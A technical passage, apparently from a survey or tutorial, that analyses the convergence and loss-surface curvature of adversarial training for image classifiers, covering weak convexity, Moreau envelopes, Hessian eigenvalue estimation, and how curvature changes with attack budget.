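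Their version of the theorem for ReLU networks illustrates the problem. It adds the constants D_θθ and D_θx to the threshold, and D_θθ remains when ε is zero. If the threshold were a prediction, gradients would stay large in clean training of a ReLU network. But Liu and colleagues trained a ReLU network (ResNet18) on clean CIFAR-10 images and found gradients of almost zero at the end.

### Large gradients close to a minimum

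Even if gradients did stay large, training could still converge. Suppose an attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1 to maximise θδ. The worst-case loss is |θ|, whose slope is 1 in absolute value everywhere except at the minimum. Gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.1, started at 0.25, moves to 0.15 and 0.05 and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05, staying within 0.05 of the minimum.

Now let the step size at step t be 1/t. These steps add up to infinity, so the parameter always reaches or crosses zero again. After each crossing, it stays within that step's length of zero. Because the steps shrink, the parameter converges to the minimum even though the gradient stays the same size. A fixed step size proportional to 1/√T, as in Theorem 2, has a similar effect, since longer runs use shorter steps and end closer to zero.

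For θ², by contrast, the slope shrinks in proportion to the distance from the minimum. The size of the gradient therefore measures progress well on a smooth loss but poorly on a loss with kinks. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*, point out that the distance from zero to the nearest subgradient is highly discontinuous in the parameters and may not approach zero during a run. They use a different measure, which works for a class of functions that includes many worst-case losses.

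### Adding a quadratic makes the loss convex

A function f is weakly convex with constant ρ if f(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ‖² is convex. Such a function may curve downwards, but by no more than the quadratic term can cancel. Every function whose gradient has Lipschitz constant ρ is weakly convex with constant ρ, because its curvature is never below −ρ.

Taking a maximum preserves weak convexity. Under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues, the loss for any fixed perturbation has a gradient with Lipschitz constant L_θθ, so adding (L_θθ/2)‖θ‖² makes the loss convex for every perturbation. The maximum of these convex functions is also convex, and it equals the worst-case loss plus the same quadratic. The worst-case loss is therefore weakly convex with constant L_θθ, and so is its average over the training images. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and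 Jordan, 2019) states this result for maxima in general.

The constant contains no term like 2εL_θx because the kinks that an attacker creates all open upwards. Such kinks are already convex, so the quadratic doesn't need to cancel them. A larger budget can still affect the constant indirectly, because L_θθ has to hold for every input the attacker can reach, and a larger budget adds more inputs.

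### The Moreau envelope

To measure progress on a weakly convex function, Davis and Drusvyatskiy use a smoothed version of it called the Moreau envelope. For a parameter r > 0, the envelope of f is

f_r(θ) = min { f(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2r) : all θ′ }.

The value f_r(θ) is the minimum, over all points θ′, of f(θ′) plus the squared distance from θ to θ′ divided by 2r. When r is below 1/ρ, a single point θ̂ attains this minimum, and f_r has a continuous gradient, (θ − θ̂)/r.

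For f(θ) = |θ|, the envelope is θ²/(2r) when |θ| is at most r and |θ| − r/2 beyond that, so a parabola replaces the kink. At θ = 0.05 with r = 1, the gradient of |θ| is 1, but the gradient of the envelope is 0.05, which is small because the minimum is near.

More generally, if the envelope's gradient at θ has norm g, then θ̂ is a distance rg from θ, the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ, and some subgradient at θ̂ has norm at most g. A small envelope gradient therefore means θ is close to a nearly stationary point, even if the gradient at θ itself is large.

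Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved that stochastic subgradient methods drive the envelope's gradient towards zero at a rate of k^(−1/4), where k is the number of steps. Their result applies if training uses the true worst-case perturbation for each image and mild Lipschitz conditions hold. Under this guarantee, halving the envelope's gradient takes 16 times as many steps. SGD has the same guarantee for the ordinary gradient on smooth non-convex losses, so the kinks don't worsen the exponent when batches are small.

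Kinks can worsen the convergence guarantee for full-batch training. On a smooth loss with exact gradients, halving the gradient takes four times as many steps, because each step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least G²/(2L). When the loss has kinks, the theorem of Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan requires 16 times as many, even if every gradient and attack is exact. Both figures are worst-case guarantees, and a particular network may need far fewer steps.

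The guarantee also has limits unrelated to the kinks. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan prove it for an iterate drawn at random from the run, not for the last iterate. A nearly stationary point can also be a bad model, as in clean training.

### Steps that raise the loss

Latorre and colleagues give a counterexample in which a training step raises the worst-case loss. The guarantee applies to methods that take this kind of step, but it does not require every step to lower the loss, so the two are consistent.

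The loss max(3u, −u) + ½v² has the two tied gradients from the earlier example, (3, 1) and (−1, 1), at (u, v) = (0, 1). The loss there is 0.5, and its minimum is zero, at u = v = 0. Moving against the first gradient with step size 0.05 leads to (−0.15, 0.95), which raises the loss to about 0.60 but reduces the distance to the minimum from 1 to 0.96. For any convex loss, a sufficiently short step against a subgradient reduces this distance. For weakly convex losses, Davis and Drusvyatskiy show that the Moreau envelope similarly falls on average, up to an error proportional to the square of the step size.

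So the counterexample doesn't show that training fails to converge, though it suggests training could be more efficient. Latorre and colleagues propose an alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several adversarial examples for each image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to natural language processing, describes it as searching for the best weighted combination of the examples' gradients. In the example above, a quarter of (3, 1) plus three quarters of (−1, 1) gives (0, 1), the shortest vector that any such weighting can produce. A step in the opposite direction lowers the loss and leaves u at zero.

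On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that DDi was more stable than PGD training and raised robustness faster in the early stages, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales a unit's outputs using their average and spread over the batch). With ReLUs and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. If following a single gradient at near-ties were a major obstacle in practice, one would expect DDi to help in this standard setting too. The result is not conclusive, though, because DDi can only combine the perturbations its attacks find, and its theory does not cover ReLUs or batch normalisation.

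### ReLUs and imperfect attacks

Weak convexity fails for ReLU networks. An example is the loss log(1 + exp(−max(θ, 0))), where a ReLU turns the parameter θ into the score of the correct class. Its slope drops from 0 to −½ at θ = 0, which creates a kink that opens downwards. Adding a quadratic cannot make the loss convex, because adding a smooth function leaves the jump in the slope unchanged. The clean loss also has this kink, so this gap in the theory comes from the network, not the attack.

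The available guarantees are weaker for functions that are only locally Lipschitz, which include ReLU networks. Xia, Lin and Deng (2025), in *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing*, note that finding even an approximately stationary point in the usual sense is intractable for this class. They use a weaker condition, Goldstein stationarity, which requires some weighted average of the gradients at points within a chosen distance to be small. Every point close enough to the minimum of |θ| meets this condition, because the slopes −1 and +1 average to zero. But their algorithm uses only values of the loss, not its gradients, and their best bound on the number of evaluations grows with the number of parameters to the power 3/2. For 10 million parameters that factor is about 30 billion, so the result is of little use as a guarantee for deep networks.

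The other gap is that the attack may not find the true maximum of the loss. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan allow it to fall short by up to τ. The average squared gradient of the envelope is then at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus 4L_θθτ. The second term doesn't shrink with longer training, so training is only guaranteed to get within some distance of a stationary point. Because the bound is on the squared gradient, halving τ lowers this floor on the gradient itself by about 30%. Nobody knows τ for PGD on a deep network, since that would require knowing the true maximum, but Croce and Hein's stronger attacks show that it isn't always negligible.

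### Recent results on convergence and cycling

Some recent work rules out kinks by assumption. Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, study how training spread over several machines escapes from local minima. They assume that each image has a single worst-case perturbation for every setting of the parameters, which makes the adversarial loss differentiable everywhere. They leave the case where several perturbations tie for worst to future work, because their methods rely on gradients and Hessians. Their assumption is weaker than strong concavity, but even logistic regression violates it. If a weight is zero, changing the corresponding pixel has no effect on the loss, so many perturbations tie under an ℓ∞ budget.

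Other work finds that adversarial training can cycle. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) models it as a game in which the model and the attacker take turns giving their best response to each other, and proves that this process may fail to converge even for a linear classifier. A best response is a much larger move than a gradient step. In a game where the model chooses θ to minimize θδ and the attacker chooses δ to maximize it, both between −1 and 1, the model's best response to δ = 1 is θ = −1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, the model moves to θ = 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Small gradient steps on the worst-case loss |θ| end up near zero instead. The result therefore shows the risk of training the model for too long against old attacks, whereas standard adversarial training recomputes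 the attacks at every step.

*AT-Field* (2026) proves that training images in different batches can form a game in which gradient descent cycles, so the training loss may not converge. This cycling can happen without kinks. For example, if one batch has the smooth loss ½(θ − 1)² and another has the smooth loss ½(θ + 1)², alternating between them with a step size of 0.1 eventually makes θ jump between about −0.05 and 0.05. A smaller step size makes the cycle smaller.

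None of these results shows that the kinks from the attack prevent convergence. The theory of weakly convex functions implies that they do not if the network is smooth, the attack is exact and the steps are short enough. There is no proof either way for the networks people train in practice, so the evidence has to come from measurements.

### Small gradients at the start

Liu and colleagues recorded the norm of the batch gradient while training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different budgets. Over the first 2,000 updates, larger budgets gave smaller gradients. The parameters moved away from their starting point more slowly, and the robust training error fell more slowly. Over the last 2,000 updates, larger budgets gave larger gradients. A smaller network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, showed the same pattern over its first and last 500 updates.

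Gradient scattering would mean abrupt changes in the gradient, but these gradients were small, so it doesn't explain the slow start. A better explanation comes from their Theorem 1, which covers linear classifiers with at least three classes and no constant term. With all weights at zero, such a classifier gives each of K classes the same probability, so its loss is log K for every input. Theorem 1 shows that as the budget grows, moving the weights away from zero brings no improvement in more and more directions. Above some budget, no direction brings any improvement, so zero weights are optimal.

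The published proof has a gap, because its threshold for the budget depends on the weights and grows without limit as the weights shrink. The conclusion still holds, by a shorter argument. If the budget is at least as large as the image, measured in the attacker's norm, the attacker can set every pixel to zero. The classifier then gives every class the same score for any weights, so the worst-case loss is at least log K.

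That threshold is for a single image, and it is far above any normal budget. With a whole training set, training can fail much earlier. Take logistic regression with two equally common classes and an ℓ∞ budget. At zero weights, the average slope of the worst-case loss in a direction w is

½(ε‖w‖₁ − m · w),

where m is half the difference between the average images of the two classes. Some direction leads downhill only if ε is smaller than the largest entry of m in absolute value. Below that limit, the steepest available descent gets weaker in proportion as ε grows. The one-parameter model behaves in the same way.

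Training fails because the attacker cancels the signal that would otherwise guide it, not because the loss has a kink at zero weights. Above the limit, even a perfect optimiser ends at zero, because the constant classifier has the lowest worst-case loss.

The theorem does not apply to deep networks, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because the loss isn't convex. They still consider it relevant because networks usually start with small weights. When they sampled random parameters for the CIFAR-10 model, the average loss was 2.3034 on clean images and 2.3071 under attack at 8/255. Both are close to log 10, or 2.3026, so an untrained network behaves much like a constant classifier.

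ReLU networks can also get stuck when every unit in a layer outputs zero for all training images. The layers before it then receive no gradient, and the output no longer depends on the image. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens in narrow networks with large budgets. In some of these cases they found a robust solution by increasing the budget gradually, so the original failure was an optimisation problem. It came from a flat region where the gradient is zero rather than from the kinks.

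### Large gradients at the end

The large gradients late in training are more consistent with gradient scattering, and Liu and colleagues interpret them as the model bouncing around in parameter space. But a simpler possibility is that the model fits the attacked images less well.

In logistic regression, the absolute value of the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. If the scores of two images are equally sensitive to each parameter, an image on which the model gives the correct class 50% therefore produces a gradient 50 times as large as one on which it gives 99%. A network that fits all its clean training images almost perfectly has tiny gradients on every image. If it can't fit the attacked images, the gradients on individual images stay large even at an exact minimum, where they sum to zero over the training set.

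If the gradients on single images have a typical norm s and average to zero over the training set, the gradient of a random batch of 128 images still has a norm of about s/11. Liu and colleagues measured batch gradients, so their plot would show large values at the end of training even if the full gradient were zero. They say that batch noise dominates the small gradient that remains after clean training. They also report that the loss covers a smaller range during training when the budget is larger. Since the loss starts at nearly the same value for every budget, it must end higher for larger budgets, as one would expect if the fit is worse.

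Dabouei and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, also found that gradients are larger and have higher variance in adversarial training than in clean training. They attribute the optimiser's difficulties to the variance, because the convergence rate of SGD with momentum depends heavily on it, so their explanation does not require kinks.

Bouncing also doesn't show by itself that the loss has kinks. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) studies a smooth, convex loss on data that no linear classifier can separate. Once the step size exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the solution, gradient descent can enter a cycle. As the step size grows further, the cycle's period doubles repeatedly until the motion becomes chaotic. The gradients then stay away from zero indefinitely,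 even though the loss has no kinks and the gradients are exact. Liu and colleagues had cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 by the end of their ResNet18 runs, which makes this kind of bouncing less likely there but doesn't rule it out.

Three measurements would help separate these causes. The gradient over the whole training set would show how much of the norm is batch noise. Comparing models at the same training loss would remove the effect of a worse fit. The third is to track the full gradient as the learning rate falls. If kinks are responsible, it should keep its size and change direction abruptly between neighbouring parameters. Liu and colleagues tested whether the attacks themselves change between neighbouring parameters. They moved a trained model by equal amounts in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found at the two points. The perturbations stayed very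 similar along random directions but much less so along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, where the robust error also rose sharply. Attacks can therefore change a great deal over a finite distance, but this test cannot distinguish a perturbation that jumps from one that moves quickly and continuously.

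## How is the curvature of an adversarial loss measured?

Liu and colleagues used the top eigenvectors of the Hessian in this test, but the full matrix is far too large to write down. For a network with 11 million parameters, about the size of a standard ResNet18, the Hessian has 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take nearly 500 terabytes to store. Researchers instead multiply the Hessian by chosen vectors and work out its largest eigenvalues from the results. With an adversarial loss, they must also decide whether the attacked images may change when the parameters do, and that decision can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

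### Multiplying by a matrix nobody writes down

Let H be the Hessian of a loss L and v a vector with one entry per parameter. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Automatic differentiation, the technique that training software uses to compute gradients, gives this product in two stages:

1. Compute the gradient ∇L(θ) and keep a record of the calculation.
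2. Take the dot product of the gradient with v, which is a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to θ while treating v as a constant.

The quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1 has the gradient (10.5θ₁ + 9.5θ₂, 9.5θ₁ + 10.5θ₂). The dot product of this gradient with v = (1, 0) is 10.5θ₁ + 9.5θ₂, and differentiating it gives (10.5, 9.5), the first column of the Hessian. Computing a Hessian-vector product this way takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient, however many parameters the network has.

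### Power iteration

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, used these products to find the top 20 eigenvalues of networks trained with different batch sizes. Liu and colleagues took over their method, which is called power iteration:

1. Start from a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Hv.
3. Record v · Hv as the current estimate of the eigenvalue.
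4. Rescale Hv to length 1 and use it as the next v.
5. Repeat until the estimate settles.

Each multiplication scales the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. In the two-parameter example, (1, 0) has equal parts along both eigenvectors. The ratio of the parts is 20 to 1 after one multiplication and 400 to 1 after two. The estimate of the largest eigenvalue starts at 10.5, then rises to 19.95 after one multiplication and 19.9999 after two.

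Convergence is this fast only because the eigenvalues are far apart. If the second is 95% of the first, the error in the estimate shrinks by only about 10% per iteration, and reducing it by a factor of 10,000 takes about 90 iterations. Yao and colleagues continued until the relative error for each eigenvalue reached 0.0001. The true eigenvalue is unknown during the run, so programs usually stop when successive estimates are close, which can be too early. In the 95% case, the remaining error is about nine times the difference between the last two estimates.

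To find the next eigenvalue, the program removes the first, a step called deflation. It replaces Hv with Hv − λ₁(v₁ · v)v₁, where λ₁ and v₁ are the eigenvalue and unit eigenvector already found. This sets the eigenvalue along v₁ to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so power iteration now converges to the second. Any error in v₁ carries over into later eigenvalues.

Many studies estimate eigenvalues from a subset of the data because using the full training set can take as much computation as training the model. If each of 20 eigenvalues took 50 iterations, the calculation would need 1,000 Hessian-vector products, each requiring a pass through the training set. At two or three gradients per product, that is 2,000 to 3,000 gradient passes. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training took about 2,200, since it ran for 200 passes through the data with ten PGD steps and one parameter update per batch.

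Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which need not be positive. If the eigenvalues are 5 and −8, it converges to −8, and a program that reports only the length of Hv will print 8. Adding 8 to every eigenvalue gives 13 and 0, so power iteration on the shifted matrix finds 13, and subtracting 8 gives the largest positive eigenvalue, 5. The sign matters for step sizes because the limit 2/λ comes from upward curvature. Liu and colleagues measure the sharpness of a minimum by the largest absolute eigenvalue, or spectral norm. They would have preferred the ratio of the largest to the smallest absolute eigenvalue, but the smallest is so close to zero in a deep network that the ratio is numerically unstable. The largest eigenvalues are normally positive near a good minimum, so the sign is unlikely to have misled them, but it is easy to report.

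### Lanczos and the whole spectrum

Power iteration discards every vector except the latest. The Lanczos method uses the same products but keeps the space spanned by v, Hv, H²v and so on. It builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors for that space and uses them to represent H's action on it as a small matrix, with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and directly beside it. After 100 products this matrix is 100 by 100, and its eigenvalues approximate those at both ends of H's spectrum, including the negative end. In the two-parameter example, two products give the eigenvalues 20 and 1 exactly.

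*Recipe: Hessian eigenvector computation for PyTorch models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, passes Hessian-vector products to ready-made sparse linear algebra routines in SciPy, a Python library. SciPy's Lanczos routine can return either the largest positive eigenvalues or the largest in absolute value.

Lanczos can also estimate how all the eigenvalues are distributed. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) applied this to large image classifiers in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*. One runs Lanczos from a random starting vector, takes the eigenvalues of the small matrix, and weights each by the squared first entry of the matching eigenvector of that matrix. In the two-parameter example with the start (1, 0), each weight is one half, which is correct because one of the two eigenvalues is 20 and the other is 1. For a large network, one averages over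 several random starts and blurs each eigenvalue slightly to get a smooth curve. PyHessian, a software library by Yao, Gholami and others, implements both this estimate and power iteration.

Two models can share the same top eigenvalues while one has many more moderately curved directions, or more directions in which the loss curves downwards. Liu and colleagues report the top 20 eigenvalues and Zhong and colleagues the top ten, so their measurements cannot distinguish such models. The density of the whole spectrum includes this information, but a plot of it can hide the largest eigenvalues. Ten outliers among 11 million eigenvalues carry about a millionth of the total weight and disappear from the plot unless its vertical axis is logarithmic.

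### Data, batch normalisation and attack strength

The curvature depends on which images go into the loss. Yao and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 images until it classified every training image correctly. The top eigenvalue was 0.64 for the loss on the training images and 32.8 for the loss on the test images. With batches of 2,048, the values were 80 and 3,769. The parameters are the same within each pair, so the roughly fiftyfold gap comes from the data alone. This is partly because cross-entropy has almost no curvature where a model is confident and right, and this network got every training image right but about 22% of test images wrong. In logistic regression, the second derivative with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the wrong class. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.001.

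A small random subset also tends to overstate the top eigenvalue. Suppose two images have Hessians with eigenvalues 10 and 0, and each is curved in the direction where the other is flat. Either image alone gives a top eigenvalue of 10, but the average of the two Hessians has eigenvalue 5 in both directions. In general, the average of the top eigenvalues over random subsets is never below the top eigenvalue of the full loss. A comparison between budgets therefore needs subsets of the same size, and preferably the same images.

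In a network with batch normalisation, the measured curvature depends on whether the software is in training or evaluation mode. In training mode, a batch normalisation layer divides by the spread of its inputs over the current batch. In evaluation mode, it divides by a stored constant. For example, suppose a weight w = 0.1 multiplies inputs of 1 and −1 from two images, labelled +1 and −1, before normalisation. In training mode, the spread is 0.1, so the scores are 1 and −1. Doubling w also doubles the spread, so the scores don't change and the curvature along w is zero. In evaluation mode, with a stored constant of 0.1, the scores are again 1 and −1, but they change with w, and the curvature is 0.197/0.1², or about 20. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao found that large outlying eigenvalues appeared quickly in networks without batch normalisation and were almost absent in networks with it, so batch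 normalisation affects the same eigenvalues that adversarial studies report. Liu and colleagues specify evaluation mode for a separate experiment on paths between trained models, but do not say which mode they used for their eigenvalues.

The measured curvature also depends on the attack, because a weaker attack produces different images and therefore a different loss. In the one-parameter model with x = 1 and ε = 0.6, the worst input for a small positive θ is 1.6, and the loss there has second derivative 0.25 × 1.6², or 0.64. An attack that gets only halfway, to 1.3, gives 0.42, and the clean input gives 0.25. PGD starts from a random point, so a program that attacks the images again at each step of power iteration multiplies by a slightly different matrix each time and may never converge. Generating the attacked images once and reusing them avoids this.

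Larger budgets might raise the eigenvalues simply by raising the scale of the loss, so Liu and colleagues also divided the eigenvalues by the average loss at ten random settings of the parameters. On CIFAR-10 that average is only 0.16% higher at a budget of 8/255 than at zero, so the correction changes almost nothing. The average also comes from untrained networks, whereas the eigenvalues come from trained ones, whose losses can differ much more between budgets.

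### Does the attack move when the parameters do?

Let g(θ, x) be the loss on one image, with the label omitted from the notation, and let x* be the worst input within the perturbation budget. One way to measure curvature is to generate x*, hold it fixed, and differentiate g(θ, x*) twice with respect to θ. This gives the fixed-attack Hessian, g_θθ, where the subscripts denote second derivatives. But the adversarial loss is φ(θ) = g(θ, x*(θ)), because the worst input generally changes with θ.

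Danskin's theorem allows one to ignore this dependence when computing the gradient, but not when differentiating a second time. Suppose x* lies strictly inside the budget and the loss bends downwards there in every direction of x. Its gradient with respect to x is then zero:

g_x(θ, x*(θ)) = 0.

This stays true as θ changes, so differentiating it with respect to θ gives

g_xθ + g_xx · dx*/dθ = 0, and therefore dx*/dθ = −g_xx⁻¹ g_xθ.

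By Danskin's theorem the gradient of φ is g_θ(θ, x*(θ)). Differentiating that, including the movement of x*, gives the full Hessian:

∇²φ = g_θθ + g_θx · dx*/dθ = g_θθ − g_θx g_xx⁻¹ g_xθ.

At such a maximum, g_xx is negative in every direction, so the last term can only add curvature. This also follows from the geometry behind Danskin's theorem, since a curve that touches φ from below cannot bend upwards more than φ does at that point. So for exact attacks, the top eigenvalue of the fixed-attack Hessian is a lower bound on the top eigenvalue of the full Hessian.

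The fixed-attack Hessian can miss all of the curvature. Let g(θ, x) = θx − x²/2 with |x| ≤ ε, which is the earlier quadratic example with c = 1. When |θ| is below ε, the attacker's best choice is x = θ, so φ(θ) = θ²/2, which has curvature 1. With x frozen, g is linear in θ, so the fixed-attack Hessian is 0. Since g_θθ = 0, g_θx = 1 and g_xx = −1, the formula gives a full Hessian of 0 − 1 × (−1) × 1 = 1. Training follows the full Hessian because each step uses a new attack. A step of size η moves θ to (1 − η)θ, which converges only if η is below 2, whereas the fixed-attack Hessian would suggest that any step size is safe. With c = 0.01, the loss curves less in x, and the full curvature rises to 100 while the fixed-attack Hessian stays at 0.

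Once |θ| exceeds ε in this example, the attacker is stuck at the limit, so the worst-case loss is a straight line and both Hessians are 0. The attacker is also at the limit at a corner of an ℓ∞ budget, where every pixel has moved by the full ε. If pushing each pixel past its limit would raise the loss further, the worst input stays at the corner when θ changes by a small enough amount, so dx*/dθ is zero and the two Hessians agree. If only some pixels are at their limits, the correction term still applies, but its derivatives with respect to the input include only the free pixels.

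A ReLU network's loss cannot bend smoothly downwards in the input, so it has no smooth maxima of this kind. Yao and colleagues found that g_xx for these networks has a rank of roughly the number of classes, which is about ten for CIFAR-10. An image has 3,072 values, so g_xx would have no inverse anyway. A free pixel can still end up on a ridge where a ReLU switches on or off, but the network's gradient jumps there, so neither Hessian is defined.

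Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst input slides along a sphere as θ changes, so the two Hessians differ even for a linear model. In logistic regression with weights w, the full Hessian for one image is

p(1 − p) x*x*ᵀ + (pε/‖w‖₂)(I − uuᵀ),

where p is the probability of the wrong class on x*, u is w scaled to length 1 and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the fixed-attack Hessian. The second comes from the rotation of the attack. With p = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and weights of length 1, the second term has eigenvalues of at most 0.05. If all 3,072 values of x* are about 0.5, the first has a top eigenvalue of about 69. Freezing the attack makes almost no difference here, unlike in the quadratic example, so the size of the error has to be checked for each model.

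### Which Hessian did Liu and Zhong compute?

Liu and colleagues write the Hessian as the second derivative of the adversarial loss, which they approximate with PGD, but they do not say whether they held the attacked images fixed when differentiating. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this probably makes no difference. Each PGD step uses only the signs of the gradient, so with the same random start, a change in θ that flips no signs leaves the attacked image unchanged. Automatic differentiation treats the sign function's slope as zero, so differentiating through every step of the attack gives the same result as holding its output fixed. Yao and colleagues computed their Hessian-vector products by automatic differentiation. If Liu and colleagues did the same, their eigenvalues are those of the fixed-attack Hessian.

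Differentiating through PGD can miss curvature. For example, when PGD maximizes θx − x²/2 over x, it takes fixed-size steps towards x = θ and ends on one of a few evenly spaced values. As θ changes, the result jumps from one value to the next. All of the true curvature of 1 comes from these jumps, which automatic differentiation misses, so it returns 0.

Zhong and colleagues used power iteration to measure eigenvalues on the CIFAR-10 training set for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. They also do not say whether they held the attacked images fixed when computing the Hessian, and they use the same symbol for the loss the attack reaches and the true maximum. By the sign argument, this choice makes no difference for ℓ∞, but it can matter for ℓ2, where a PGD step usually follows the gradient's direction and changes continuously with θ. They probably held the images fixed, since that is the usual practice,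 but knowing this would help when comparing norms. Their networks also use softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth approximation to the ReLU. This removes the network's own kinks but makes smooth interior maxima possible, and the two Hessians differ at those maxima.

The theory in Liu and colleagues' appendix uses a different matrix. Their proof for logistic regression fixes the norm of the weights at 1 but then differentiates in every direction, even though weights with a fixed norm cannot move in every direction. This gives p(1 − p) xxᵀ, where x is the clean image, whereas the fixed-attack and full Hessians both contain the attacked image. For both reasons, the theorem does not strictly describe the curvature of the loss used in training.

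### Curvature at a kink

Even the full Hessian does not show a kink. In the one-parameter model with ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at θ = 0. The second derivative is 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04 just to the left of that point and 0.64 just to the right, and neither value reflects the jump.

Finite differences do respond to it. The central difference with step h is

[φ(θ + h) − 2φ(θ) + φ(θ − h)] / h²,

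and for a smooth function it approaches the second derivative as h shrinks. At the kink, h = 0.01 gives about 60, nearly 100 times the larger of the two second derivatives. The figure is roughly the jump in slope divided by h, so it has no limit. Comparing several step sizes therefore reveals whether a large value comes from curvature or from a kink.

| Loss at θ = 0 | Second derivative from automatic differentiation nearby | Difference, h = 0.1 | h = 0.01 | h = 0.001 |
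|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth bowl, θ²/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-parameter model, ε = 0.6 | 0.04 or 0.64 | 6.3 | 60 | 600 |
| Average of 50,000 shifted absolute values | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the most relevant to a large training set. Suppose the loss on each image is |θ − a|, with a kink at a different point a for each image, and the values of a are spread uniformly between −1 and 1. Every term has a second derivative of zero except at its own kink. But averaged over all a, the loss for |θ| ≤ 1 is

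½ ∫ |θ − a| da = (θ² + 1)/2,

where the integral runs from −1 to 1. This is a smooth bowl with curvature 1. With 50,000 images, the kinks are 0.00004 apart and each changes the average slope by 0.00004. A step of ordinary size crosses thousands of them, and their combined effect is the same as that of true curvature. Gradient descent settles near the minimum only for step sizes below 2, yet automatic differentiation returns zero at almost every θ. Adding more images does not help, since it only averages more zeros.

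A deep network's attacks probably switch at many different parameter settings. If so, the Hessian computed with fixed attacks could understate the curvature that the optimiser encounters. Feng and Paudice kept the attacked images fixed when they measured a decline in the top eigenvalue, so their result does not rule out a higher effective curvature from attacks that move or switch between steps.

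A direct check is possible without computing the full Hessian. Choose a unit direction v, move the parameters to θ + hv and θ − hv, attack the images again at each point, and compute

v · [∇L_adv(θ + hv) − ∇L_adv(θ − hv)] / (2h).

The next step is to repeat the calculation with the attacked images kept fixed at those computed for θ. This version still includes any kinks from the network's ReLUs, so the difference between the two results isolates the effect of the changing attack. If the difference stays constant as h shrinks, that suggests the attacks move smoothly or have many tiny kinks. Growth like 1/h suggests a single large kink. Both runs need the same random starts for PGD, and h cannot be too small, or rounding errors in the gradients will dominate the result.

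The changing attack may add most of its curvature in directions other than the top eigenvector of the fixed-attack Hessian, which is the obvious choice for v. Power iteration could search for the direction of highest curvature, using these finite differences in place of Hv. Near kinks, however, doubling v need not double the change in the gradient, so the finite differences are not products of a fixed matrix with v, and the iteration is not guaranteed to converge.

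## Does curvature rise with the size of the attack?

In most published measurements, networks trained against larger attack budgets have larger top Hessian eigenvalues. Part of this increase can arise without kinks in the loss, because an attack makes the model less certain of the correct class, and cross-entropy curves more where the model is uncertain. Yao and colleagues found the opposite trend, but they probably measured the curvature of the clean loss.

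### Larger budgets, larger eigenvalues

Liu and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0 to 8/255. As a local measure of gradient scattering, they computed the top 20 Hessian eigenvalues of each trained network's loss at its own training budget. The eigenvalues rose with the budget on both datasets.

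However, according to Feng and Paudice, this study computes the Hessian with the attacked images held fixed, as do those of Yao and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues. The eigenvalues can therefore rise even if the attack never switches.

Liu and colleagues divided the eigenvalues by the average loss at random parameters. This hardly affects the comparison across attack budgets, because an untrained network performs at about chance level at every budget. The division changes the comparison between the smallest and largest budgets by 1.7% on MNIST and by less on CIFAR-10.

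Trained networks differ much more. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was 99% without an attack. Under attack at the training budget, it was 82% at 4/255, 64% at 8/255 and 48% at 16/255. Comparing eigenvalues across budgets therefore also means comparing networks that fit their training data well with networks that fit it badly.

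### How a smaller margin adds curvature

Logistic regression shows why the fit matters. Let the margin be m = y w · x, which is positive when the model classifies the image correctly. The probability of the wrong class is then p = 1/(1 + exp(m)). With the attack held fixed, each image adds x*x*ᵀ to the Hessian with weight p(1 − p), where x* is the attacked image.

At a margin of 2, p is 0.119 and the curvature weight is 0.105. If an attack reduces the margin to 1, p rises to 0.269 and the weight to 0.197. The weight nearly doubles, although the loss is smooth at both points. A harder image with a margin of 1 before any attack would have the same weight.

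| Margin removed by the attack | Remaining margin | Loss | Curvature weight | Weight divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.197 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.36 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.197 | 0.15 |
| 4 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.105 | 0.05 |

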